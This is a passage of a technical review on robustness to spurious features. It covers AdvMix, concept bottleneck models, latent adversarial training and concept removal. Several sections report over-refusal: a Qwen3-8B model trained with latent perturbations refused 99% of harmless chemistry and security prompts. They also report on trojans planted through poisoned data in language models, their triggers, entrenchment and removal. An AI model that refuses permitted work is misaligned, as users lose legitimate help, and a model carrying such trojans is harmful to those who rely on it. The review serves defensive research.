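Gowal and colleagues used pixel training mainly as a comparison for their own method, which perturbs the latent variables of an image generator, StyleGAN. These variables are a list of numbers that StyleGAN turns into a picture. Some act at coarse resolutions and control features such as a face's pose, while others act at fine resolutions and mostly control colour. Replacing one face's fine variables with another's gives it the other's colouring without changing its pose.

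The method, called AdvMix, treats the coarse variables as possibly relevant to the label and the fine ones as irrelevant. It handles each training picture as follows:

1. It searches for latent variables from which the generator can reproduce the picture.
2. It keeps the coarse variables and replaces the fine ones with a random set.
3. It adjusts the fine variables, within a small range around that set, to increase the classifier's error. If the classifier still gives the right answer, it tries again with another random set, up to five sets in total.
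4. It trains the classifier on the resulting picture with the original label.

Training minimises the average of max L(f(dec(z_coarse, z_fine)), y), where the maximum is over the permitted values of z_fine. Here dec is the generator, f the classifier, L the loss and y the label. In this report's terms, changing z_fine is a targeted perturbation, applied to a whole block of variables instead of one direction.

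On the CelebA faces, Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise smiles:

| Training method | Accuracy on smiles |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.22% |
| Pixel perturbations, budget 4/255 | 91.11% |
| Pixel perturbations, budget 8/255 | 89.29% |
| Random fine variables | 90.36% |
| Worst-case fine variables (AdvMix) | 92.29% |

AdvMix reduced the error from 9.78% to 7.71%, a cut of 21%. It was also the most accurate method on three other facial attributes. The paper presents the 21% as a reduction in the effect of spurious correlations, but the test used the ordinary CelebA test set, in which any such correlations presumably still held. The researchers attribute the improvement to slight differences in fine style between the training and test photographs. The result therefore shows better accuracy on normal photographs but doesn't measure reliance on spurious features.

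The coloured digits do measure reliance on colour, because colour is unrelated to the label in the test images. In one version, every digit had one fixed colour in training, and the generator was trained mostly on zeros. AdvMix still reached 98.79% on randomly coloured digits, compared with 97.63% when the fine variables were random. The worst-case search mattered much more in a harder version, with a linear classifier and a generator trained almost entirely on red digits. Random variables rarely produced any other colour, and accuracy was 53.56%, while AdvMix searched for the colours that caused mistakes and reached 85.00%.

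Each digit had one fixed colour in training, so the training data alone were not enough to identify colour as the shortcut, and AdvMix needed other information. Its generator could change a digit's colour while keeping its shape, so it could produce combinations that never occurred in training. The researchers also decided that the variables controlling colour were irrelevant to the label. Learning a disentangled representation, in which different variables control different properties, can make it possible to change colour separately, but it doesn't establish that colour should be ignored.

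In CelebA, perturbing the fine variables is reasonable if the task is to recognise smiles, but if the task is to recognise blond hair, the same perturbation may change the hair colour while the label stays "blond". The classifier would then learn to ignore the feature it needs. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't always know which variations should affect the label. Their results support perturbing a known spurious feature but provide little evidence about whether perturbing everything would work.

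### Concept bottleneck models

Choosing which concept to perturb is easier in a concept bottleneck model, whose units have human labels. The model has two parts. A concept predictor r turns the image into a list of concept values, such as 0.9 for "webbed feet" and 0.1 for "curved beak". A label predictor g, often just a weighted sum, turns those values into an answer. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give the usual objective:

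minimise L_label(g(r(x)), y) + λL_concept(r(x), c)

Here c is the list of annotated concepts for image x, and λ controls how much weight training gives to predicting them accurately. If the model misclassifies a bird, someone can inspect the concept values, correct "webbed feet" by hand and see whether the classification improves. A post-hoc version keeps the network's existing layers and measures their activations along a direction for each concept, which avoids retraining the whole network.

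A concept bottleneck model might be expected to be robust because it has to ignore anything that doesn't affect the named concepts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, using an image generator with its own concept layer. They could add noise to the generator's latent variables, which gradually changes the whole picture, or flip selected concepts and regenerate the picture. They then gave the pictures to a standard ResNet-50 and to a post-hoc bottleneck built on the same kind of network.

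One of their datasets was CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with annotated attributes. The table shows how often each classifier changed its answer on generated birds:

| Perturbation | Standard network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise of size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 1 of 15 concepts flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
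| 5 of 15 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 of 15 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck was slightly less stable in every row, but only the difference for five concepts stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, latent noise hardly ever changed either classifier's predictions, and flipping ten concepts changed about 6% of them.

Worst-case attacks produced a clearer difference. The bottleneck was more robust than the standard network to attacks on the latent variables and less robust to attacks on the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck moves sensitivity instead of removing it. This makes sense, because a bottleneck can filter out variations that don't affect its concepts, but its output depends entirely on those concepts.

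The size of the concept vocabulary had no consistent effect either. With 27 concepts on RIVAL-10, the bottleneck changed 9.29% of its answers under the largest set of flips, and the standard network changed 9.42%. With 36 concepts, the bottleneck changed more of its answers than the standard network, 3.11% compared with 2.65%. Across perturbations on CUB, the number of concepts that changed poorly predicted how many answers changed. The shift in the bottleneck's concept values predicted this better, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to some concepts mattering little to the task.

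All of these figures measure stability, and high stability isn't always desirable here. The generator redraws the bird after each flip. If ten of its fifteen attributes change, the bird may well look like another species, in which case a good classifier should change its answer. The study counts any change from the answer that both classifiers gave before the perturbation as a failure, even when the change is justified. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with large pixel perturbations. A test of reliance on spurious features would have to flip only attributes irrelevant to the species, or change the background and keep every attribute of the bird the same.

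### Making concept attacks harder

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, tried to make a bottleneck resist changes to its concept values. The model had 312 concepts and distinguished 15 species from CUB. When the label predictor is a weighted sum, the distance from an image's concept values to the boundary between its true species y and another species t has a simple formula:

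distance = m / ‖w_y − w_t‖

In this formula, m is the margin by which the score for y exceeds the score for t, and w_y and w_t are the weights that the two species give to the concepts. The training method, called SPECTRA, adds a penalty of −log(1 + d²), where d is the smallest such distance, so that larger distances reduce the loss. The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty strength | Accuracy | Perturbation needed |
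|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The paper's abstract reports that the required perturbation increases from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy stays within 2.2% of the baseline, but these two results come from different models. The model that requires a perturbation of 4,249 is 10.6 points less accurate than the baseline, and the model that loses only two points requires a perturbation of 14.30.

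The largest distances also can't be taken literally. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. A model that correctly labels 61.6% of images from 15 species must give different labels to different images. So for any list it labels correctly, there is another list at most 17.7 away that it labels differently, and the smallest change needed to alter the label can't exceed that distance. The average of 4,249 must come from misclassified examples or from the way the paper calculates the norm. Even a distance of 14.30 would mean completely flipping about 204 of the 312 concepts.

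The formula also shows that a model can become stable by making less use of its concepts. If two species have nearly the same weights, ‖w_y − w_t‖ is close to zero and the distance between them can be very large, with a constant term determining which of the two the model favors regardless of the concepts. The falling accuracy is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Sridhar didn't test the model on images with a broken spurious correlation, so the experiment can't show whether the model kept the right concepts.

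### Separating attributes that occur together

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, used more selective perturbations. In their models, a neural network estimates attributes such as a traffic sign's colour and shape. A probabilistic circuit, which models how likely different combinations of attributes and classes are, then turns the estimates into an answer.

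The improved version tolerates a few wrong attributes, much as an error-correcting code does with digits. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, the model can tolerate (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. In a task of adding five handwritten digits, d was 5, so it could tolerate two. When an attacker changed the pixels by up to 0.11 to corrupt one digit, the original version's accuracy fell below 40%, while the improved version's stayed above 80%.

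The improvement mostly disappeared on traffic signs. There, d was 3, which allows for one error, but an attack on a single attribute also damaged the estimates of others. In that dataset, diamond-shaped signs are always white. Chen and Zhao suspected that the network used shape to judge colour and colour to judge shape, so that one error spread to several attributes. They call this attack propagation.

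To reduce it, they generated adversarial examples against one randomly chosen attribute at a time and trained the network on both the altered and the original images. Suppose the network identifies diamonds partly by their whiteness. An attack on colour pushes the image's features away from white, but the shape label is still "diamond", so the network has to depend less on whiteness to get the shape right. After this training, attacking one attribute caused much smaller drops in the others, and both versions of the model became more robust.

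This result is encouraging for targeted perturbation. The method attacks each attribute in turn, so it needs a label for every attribute but no list of spurious pairs. However, the measured improvement may have another explanation. Adversarial training generally makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, which would reduce the damage to the other attributes even if the network still used whiteness to recognise diamonds. An attack can also change the network's colour estimate without making the sign look less white to a person. A more convincing test would check whether the network correctly identifies the shape of a black or blue diamond.

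### Why a stable concept can still depend on the background

A unit named "webbed feet" may detect water instead of feet. The concept predictor learns from pictures and annotations, so it can learn shortcuts just as an ordinary classifier can. Suppose someone trains a bottleneck on Waterbirds and, for simplicity, every waterbird has webbed feet and no landbird does. Water then predicts the "webbed feet" annotation in 95% of the training images, and it may be easier to learn to detect than small feet that are often out of sight.

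Now suppose the label predictor outputs "waterbird" whenever the unit's value is above 0.5, and training has made this output stable under changes of up to 0.3. If the image shows a landbird in front of a lake, the unit detects the water and outputs 0.95. The model predicts "waterbird", and would still do so if the value were lowered to 0.65. The label predictor's rule is sensible, because a bird with webbed feet would be a waterbird, but the value it receives is wrong because the unit responded to the water.

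For small changes, the background's effect on the score is the concept value's sensitivity to the background multiplied by the score's sensitivity to the concept value. Perturbing the concept layer while the concept predictor stays frozen can reduce only the second sensitivity, so it can't make the unit depend more on the feet. If the concept is badly grounded, reducing that sensitivity makes the score rely less on the background, but it also discards the concept, including any real information about feet that the unit contains.

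Sridhar proves that robustness in concept space implies robustness in pixel space. If the concept predictor's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, then moving the concepts by a distance d requires a pixel change of at least d/L. The proof is correct, but it gives little protection against background changes, because replacing a forest with a lake is a very large pixel change that can easily exceed d/L.

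If the concept predictor can also change during perturbation training, it may improve or get worse. It could make answers more stable by pushing its outputs further from the decision boundary, possibly by strengthening whichever cue is easiest to detect. In Waterbirds, that cue may be the water. The annotations limit this only in the few training images where the bird and background don't match.

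There is some evidence that real bottlenecks have this problem. The survey by Sinha and Zhang describes a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues, who mapped which pixels influenced each concept. The maps covered the places where the concepts appeared, but also irrelevant areas such as the background. In a later study, Raman and colleagues masked the part of an image that contained a concept and found that models still gave values for it. Sinha and Zhang point out that the usual training objective does not tie a concept to a particular part of the image.

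Masking shows that a model's prediction of a concept doesn't depend on the part of the image where the concept appears, but this doesn't mean the model relies on a spurious feature. A person who can't see a duck's feet can still infer from its bill that they are webbed. A model that does the same is using the bird, which is a core feature for this task. Changing the background tests whether the prediction depends on a spurious feature.

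Concept values can also contain information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. For instance, a unit for webbed feet might output 0.93 when the bird is on water and 0.91 when it is on land, and the label predictor could learn to use the difference. Sinha and Zhang report that training the concepts and labels together causes substantial leakage. Uniform perturbation could help, since noise of 0.1 would obscure a difference of 0.02 while leaving the difference between present and absent clear. But it wouldn't help with a unit that outputs 0.95 for water and 0.05 for forest, because that spurious signal is as large as the real one would be.

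A direct test would be fairly easy to build with Waterbirds, because its birds come from CUB, whose photographs already have attribute annotations. Researchers could train a concept bottleneck on Waterbirds images and then place each test bird on both a land background and a water background. If the value of the "webbed feet" unit changes with the background, the unit is badly grounded, even if the final answer is stable under concept perturbations. Running the test before and after perturbation training would show whether the training improved the grounding or only the stability.

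## Training against perturbed hidden activations

Latent adversarial training applies uniform perturbations to a network's hidden activations, so it is close to the kind of training the two hypotheses disagree about. However, most tests have used planted behaviours instead of natural shortcuts like the Waterbirds background.

To write down the objective, split a network into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second, g, turns those activations into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input:

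minimise Σᵢ max L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations:

minimise Σᵢ max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, yᵢ is the correct answer and ε is the perturbation budget. The adversary takes several gradient steps to find a δᵢ that makes the loss large. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network answers correctly despite δᵢ. If f were frozen and g were linear, this would be the linear model from earlier, in which a limited budget can shift weight onto a spurious feature.

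Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that perturbing hidden activations can expose failures that developers haven't foreseen. Their main example is a trojan, a behaviour planted in a model that appears when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be one word or a small patch of pixels, so a search through all possible inputs is unlikely to find it. Hidden layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form, so an adversary that perturbs them may be able to activate the part of the network that responds to the trigger without finding the trigger itself.

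The adversary can also create activations that no real input would produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because it may cover failures that no known input causes. But the adversary may also waste perturbations on states that never occur, so Casper and colleagues clip each perturbed activation to the range seen in the current batch.

The same argument could apply to a shortcut, since a latent adversary might activate "water" in a picture of a landbird in a forest. But the adversary might weaken "landbird" instead, as any uniform perturbation might.

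### Planted trojans in three tasks

Casper and colleagues ran experiments on image classification, text classification and text generation. In each task, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight trojans, then fine-tuned it again on clean data with one of three methods: ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training, or random latent perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones. For the text models, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the word embeddings (the input vectors that represent words), because gradient steps can't be applied directly to words.

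The image model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of its eight trojans used a 64 × 64 pixel patch as the trigger, and the other four used a natural feature that some ImageNet pictures already contained. Both kinds made the model output a randomly chosen wrong label.

The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, judged whether a passage described someone being injured. For each of its trojans, the researchers repeated a single mislabelled passage 250 times in the training data. The text generator was Llama-2-7b-chat. Its triggers were words such as "charlie", and its trojan responses were nonsense sentences, including one about a stolen figurine and a grapefruit. Each of these trojans appeared in only 25 examples.

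Every method trades some ordinary performance for robustness, so the researchers plotted ordinary performance against resistance to the trojans for many budgets and stages of training, and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The table compares how much latent and ordinary adversarial training each improved on the starting point.

| Task and type of trojan | Latent compared with ordinary adversarial training |
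|---|---|
| Images, patch trigger | 68% greater improvement in area |
| Images, natural-feature trigger | 1.5% greater |
| Text classification | 1.0% greater |
| Text generation, Anthropic-HH data | Latent training better |
| Text generation, BeaverTails data | Ordinary training better |

The natural-feature triggers are the most like ordinary spurious features, and latent training had almost no advantage on them. The figure only compares two methods, so both may have removed the natural-feature trojans. This is plausible because clean ImageNet pictures contain the natural features along with correct labels, so ordinary fine-tuning contradicts the trojan. No clean picture contains the patch, so the clean data provide no such correction for it. The paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, latent training helps most when the data contain no information about a feature, whereas a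 shortcut is a feature that continues to help the model fit the data.

The two text-generation experiments used the same eight trojans but gave opposite rankings, so the choice of fine-tuning data was enough to reverse the result. Both datasets consist of better and worse chatbot responses, and nothing obvious about them predicts which method would do better.

The results also depended on which layer was perturbed. Perturbing the last activations before pooling worked best in the ResNet-50, but early layers worked best in the language models (layer 3 of 24 in the classifier and layer 4 of 32 in the generator). This does not fit well with the idea that latent attacks work because later representations are more abstract, although perturbing an early layer can still affect everything after it. Casper and colleagues chose the layers by sweeping for high ordinary and robust performance. Ordinary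 adversarial training has no layer to choose, so the comparison somewhat favours latent training.

They also tried budgets that allowed larger changes to activations that normally vary more, and found no clear difference. In the linear model, the relative scale of core and spurious activations mattered a great deal. These results don't contradict that, because the experiments measured trojan removal and attack resistance, where no core feature competes with a correlated spurious one.

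### When training strengthens a trojan

All three methods made a trojan in the text generator stronger under some settings and at some stages of training. Casper and colleagues call this entrenchment and measure it by the model's loss on the trojan response. The loss fell, which means the model became more likely to produce the nonsense sentence after its trigger, even though the second round of training never included the triggers. They did not test whether the strengthened trojans were harder to remove, so the result supports only the first half of the entrenchment hypothesis, and only for some runs.

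Random perturbations strengthened the trojans too, which makes the adversary's search in latent adversarial training a less likely cause. Random perturbations are also poor at activating any particular concept. Llama 2 7B's activations at each word have 4,096 dimensions, so a random perturbation of length ε typically moves them only about ε/64 along any chosen direction. Random perturbations therefore probably didn't strengthen the trojans by repeatedly activating them.

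Two possible causes remain, both shared by all three methods. Perturbing the network in almost any way during fine-tuning may have this effect, or the extra training on clean text may have it even without perturbation. Comparing the three methods can't separate these causes because all three involve perturbations. Separating them would require a fourth model, trained on the same clean text for the same number of steps without perturbation.

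Other experiments show that the second cause is at least possible. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove trojans from five models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. In one model, DPO without any perturbation strengthened the trojan.

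In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect of clean data. They fine-tuned a small image network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labelled 9.8% of them as 7. This rate rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the increase was not due to the amount of data.

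Their explanation uses ridge regression, like the linear model earlier. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the general features of the task, so the model can attribute the unwanted behaviour to either. Clean examples have the same task features without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The predicted strength of the trojan is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

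Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty discourages the model from using the task features and the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. In a language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples, the trojan appeared in 0% and 72% of responses, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the close match doesn't test the formula.

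This may be only a small part of what happened in the Llama experiments. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples in one round of training, while Casper and colleagues trained on clean data afterwards. The first round in the Llama experiments also contained about 100 times as many other examples as poisoned ones, so the model had plenty of contrasting examples from the start. The cause of the entrenchment is still unknown, but the random control makes it hard to attribute the effect to adversarial perturbation alone.

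### Aiming at a particular failure

Sheshadri and colleagues changed what the adversary tries to do. In the version above, the adversary pushes the model away from the correct answer in whatever way increases the loss most. In theirs, it pushes the model towards a chosen bad response ỹ:

minimise over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The model then learns to give the good response despite the disturbance. This method is called targeted latent adversarial training, where "targeted" describes the output. The disturbance can still go in any direction, so it is a uniform perturbation in the sense used so far.

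The five models in the trojan experiment had learned to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that a defender knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't know the phrase. They used a separate set of harmful responses as the adversary's target, perturbed activations at four layers, and combined this with DPO. They then used a reward model to score how safe the models' answers were when prompts contained the phrase.

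In the four models where DPO alone did not strengthen the trojan, these scores started between −12.9 and −4.6. DPO alone raised them to between −8.7 and −1.3, and DPO with latent perturbations raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. DPO with latent perturbations also worked on the fifth model, whose trojan DPO alone had strengthened. When the researchers gave both methods an approximate version of that model's phrase, the scores were −12.7 for DPO alone and 2.4 with latent perturbations. Scores on prompts without the phrase were usually slightly lower with latent perturbations than with DPO alone, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

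This is the best evidence that latent perturbations can remove an unwanted behaviour without using its trigger. Unlike the Llama comparison, it includes a baseline trained the same way without perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues think the method may remove the circuitry behind the behaviour, but say their results don't yet confirm this.

Another of their experiments measured how easily a removed capability returns. They trained models to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. This closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the forgetting had not used latent perturbations, and 59.9% when it had. The perturbations made the removal more durable, but retraining still closed most of the gap, so much of the unwanted knowledge was evidently still encoded.

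The perturbation can also be a fixed direction. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates a single shift in a classifier's activations towards the class that the trojan produces, then fine-tunes the classifier to give the correct label even when that shift is applied. The shift is a targeted perturbation in the sense used so far.

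Removal is still unreliable in general. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) report in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that existing defences for language models have not worked consistently across models and types of attack.

Targeted latent training also works only if bad outputs are recognisable. Harmful text looks different from harmless text, so the researchers could give the adversary a target. Waterbirds has only two labels, so an adversary that pushes a landbird's score away from "landbird" is already pushing it towards "waterbird", and naming the wrong answer adds no information. The mistake also can't be recognised from the output, because "waterbird" is the correct answer for half of the pictures in a balanced test. The model is using a shortcut when it gives an answer for the wrong reason, and neither version of the objective takes the reason into account.

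### How the training changes refusal

Latent training can also change how a deep network represents a concept, unlike in the linear model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied this in three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained with perturbed word embeddings, and one trained with perturbations at layer 4.

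The researchers gave each model 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the difference in its activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. The first two directions explained about 54% and 20% of the variation in the latent-trained model, 49% and 5% in the standard model, and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model.

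Latent training concentrated the model's representation of refusal, mostly by adding a strong second direction. The researchers had expected perturbations to spread refusal over more directions. The more concentrated representation also made the model more vulnerable to attacks tailored to its own activations.

This shows that latent training can reorganise what a network encodes, at least in one model with one training recipe. It doesn't settle which hypothesis is right, because refusal is a behaviour that developers want, and the study didn't separate the features that should cause refusal from those that merely accompany it. If training concentrated a shortcut in the same way, the shortcut might influence the output more while becoming easier to locate and remove. Under the entrenchment hypothesis, shortcuts become stronger or harder to remove, and in this case only the first could be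 true.

### How far trojans resemble shortcuts

Trojans and shortcuts are both features that change a model's answer when they shouldn't. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trojan's trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and trained a model on the result. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then made the model more likely to answer "cat". ImageNet also contains triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model label it "tennis ball".

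Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 natural trojans in 56 ordinary models. In one model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the rating of 90% of the test reviews, perhaps because of the review website Rotten Tomatoes. Tao and colleagues attribute natural trojans mainly to the composition of the training data, which also gives rise to shortcuts. Scanners designed for planted trojans found at most 65 of the 315, so methods that work on planted trojans may not work on natural ones.

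Trojans and shortcuts differ in how often they appear. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's support as the set of training examples that contain it. They define its strength as how much adding one more such example to the training set changes the model's output on examples with that feature. A trojan needs high strength because its support is small. In one of their experiments, only 1% of the images contained the trigger. A feature like grass has large support and low strength, since one more picture of grass hardly changes the model's output. The Waterbirds background is similar, since it appears in every picture.

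The more important difference is whether the feature helps predict the label during the training meant to remove it. In the experiments by Casper and colleagues, the clean data contained no patches or trigger words. Ignoring those triggers didn't raise the model's loss, so even a weak training signal against them could be enough to remove the trojan. If perturbation training uses the ordinary Waterbirds data, the background still predicts the label. A network that stops using the background will have a higher training loss unless it gets better at recognizing the birds. Success in removing trojans is therefore weak evidence that the same method would remove shortcuts.

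Evidence of entrenchment doesn't apply directly to spurious features either. Perturbations can strengthen trojans that the data no longer reward, but they won't necessarily strengthen a rewarded spurious feature even more. The trojans were memorised nonsense sentences, which depend on a rare word and have no core feature to compete with. A background competes with the bird for influence over the same label, and the entrenchment results don't show how perturbations affect that competition.

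A closer comparison is perturbation training on data that still contains the trojan. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with pixel perturbations on CIFAR-10 in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. In one experiment they added a small checkerboard trigger only to images from one class and kept the correct labels. The checkerboard agreed with the label, as a shortcut does, although it was still rare. Adversarial training with a larger l-infinity budget made the trigger more effective, until at 12/255 it worked every time. At 16/255 it almost never worked, but accuracy on clean images had fallen to about 70%.

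The explanation is probably the same as for the colour cue in the previous section, except that here the largest budget was also big enough to disrupt the cue. Changing the type of perturbation mattered more than changing its size. An adversary that shifted pixels, which can break up a checkerboard, reduced the trigger's success to 3.0% while keeping 84.2% accuracy. Random shifts that gave similar accuracy left the trigger's success at 45.0%, so the adversary's search did make a difference here.

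*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) draws on five studies to report that making models robust to some adversarial attacks can make them more vulnerable to trojans. Gao and colleagues' results qualify this pattern, because such robustness can increase or decrease that vulnerability, depending on the type and size of the perturbation.

Predictions based on natural shortcuts may be especially stable under perturbation. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained networks to convergence on data with a spurious correlation, then perturbed the training inputs. Predictions changed far more often on examples that broke the correlation than on those that fitted it. Kumar attributes this to the network learning a shared rule for the examples that fit but learning each exception separately. Giving more weight to the examples with less stable predictions raised worst-group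 accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

The perturbations in that study helped to find the exceptions, and the network was then trained normally on rebalanced data. Perturbation training would instead increase the loss on those same fragile examples. This could push the network to learn a better rule based on the birds. But if the perturbations make the exceptions too hard to fit, the network may keep the rule based on the background.

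### Natural cues and newer models

No published study seems to have tested whether latent adversarial training changes how much a model relies on a natural shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) proposes a version of the method to make language models less sensitive to how a question is phrased. Phrasing is a natural surface feature, but a model can be sensitive to it without learning that certain phrasings predict certain answers.

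Published tests also seem to have used only fairly small models. All the language models that Sheshadri and colleagues used had fewer than ten billion parameters. The largest in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses latent training to stop models from leaking private information, has nine billion. Latent training needs access to a model's activations and gradients, so outside researchers can't test it on the leading commercial models.

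*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result to a test on natural shortcuts. The researchers applied targeted latent training to Qwen3-8B, using 4,947 harmful prompts paired with refusals and a large set of ordinary prompts to preserve the model's usefulness. They then tested it on 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about chemistry or computer security. The original model refused 53% of these, and the latent-trained model refused 99%.

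In the training data, alarming words and topics probably predicted that refusal was correct. The core feature is whether answering would do harm, and these test prompts separate it from alarming words and topics. A refusal rate of 99% suggests that the trained model relied almost entirely on how a prompt looked. The model still did well on general knowledge and arithmetic tests, so it hadn't simply lost the ability to answer questions. Training seems to have entrenched a surface cue that the original model already used.

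However, the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same refusals without latent perturbations, so training on thousands of refusals alone could explain the result. Merzouk and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B with latent perturbations on 66 short statements about personality, such as "I insult people", which the model had to disagree with. That version resisted attacks about as well but refused only 66% of the harmless prompts. Latent perturbations therefore don't always produce near-total refusal, and the training examples may matter more than the perturbations.

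## Removing or suppressing a named concept

Uniform latent perturbation doesn't target a particular concept. If designers already know that a concept such as gender or a water background is spurious, it seems simpler to remove that concept from the activations or stop training from strengthening it. The hard part is finding the concept without also picking up features correlated with it.

### How a gender probe picks up profession

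Suppose a model predicts people's professions from their biographies, and its designers don't want it to use gender. They could train a linear probe to predict gender from the activations h, then project out the probe's direction w (scaled to length one), replacing h with h − (w·h)w. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) repeats these two steps until linear probes can no longer predict gender. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that INLP can fail even under favourable conditions.

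Their proof assumes that profession and gender occupy separate coordinates and that the gender coordinates alone predict gender perfectly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. The usual logistic loss leads to the same solution if training continues long enough. If profession also separates women from men among the examples nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the trained probe uses profession even though the gender coordinates are sufficient.

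The paper illustrates this with one profession coordinate and one gender coordinate. For example, let the first be positive for nurses and negative for professors, and the second positive for women and negative for men:

| Person | Profession, gender | Margin, gender-only probe | Margin, equal-weight probe | Profession after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
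| Male professor | −1, −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Female professor | −1, 3 | 3 | 1.41 | −2 |
| Male nurse | 1, −3 | 3 | 1.41 | 2 |

Both probes identify everyone's gender correctly, but the second has the wider margin because its nearest examples are 1.41 from the boundary, compared with 1 for the first. Projecting out the second probe's direction replaces the profession coordinate with half the difference between profession and gender.

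After the projection, a fair classifier that reads only the profession coordinate can't classify the female nurse or the male professor. Another female nurse, at (1, 2), gets a score of −0.5, so the classifier labels her a professor, while the male nurse gets a score of 2. The classifier now uses gender in reverse, just as the linear head did with the background when the perturbed direction also contained part of the bird. A second round of INLP would remove the only direction left.

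Adversarial removal has a similar problem. This method trains the probe and network together and penalises the network when the probe succeeds. Kumar and colleagues proved that a network can keep using the concept while the probe is no more accurate than it would be on a clean representation. The network that uses the concept can also have a wider margin on the main task, and training then favours that network.

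### Damage to clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on three real text datasets and a synthetic one. In MultiNLI, the concept was again the presence of negation words. In one Twitter dataset, the task was to detect mentions and the concept was the author's gender. In the other, the task was to predict sentiment and the concept was the author's race. In the synthetic data, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length.

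They began with clean classifiers, trained only on examples with the same value of the concept, so that the concept couldn't help with the task. A good removal method should not change such a classifier's predictions. On the synthetic data, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance (50%), and did so faster when task and concept were more strongly correlated. At every nonzero level of correlation, accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI and below 60% on the Twitter datasets.

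Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. When the concept and the label agreed in 80% of the synthetic examples, accuracy began to drop after several rounds. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The original classifier was much less sensitive to length, so trying to remove the spurious feature had made the classifier rely on it more.

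Adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI but didn't eliminate it, and it brought no significant reduction on the other three datasets. It also made a clean MultiNLI classifier start using negation.

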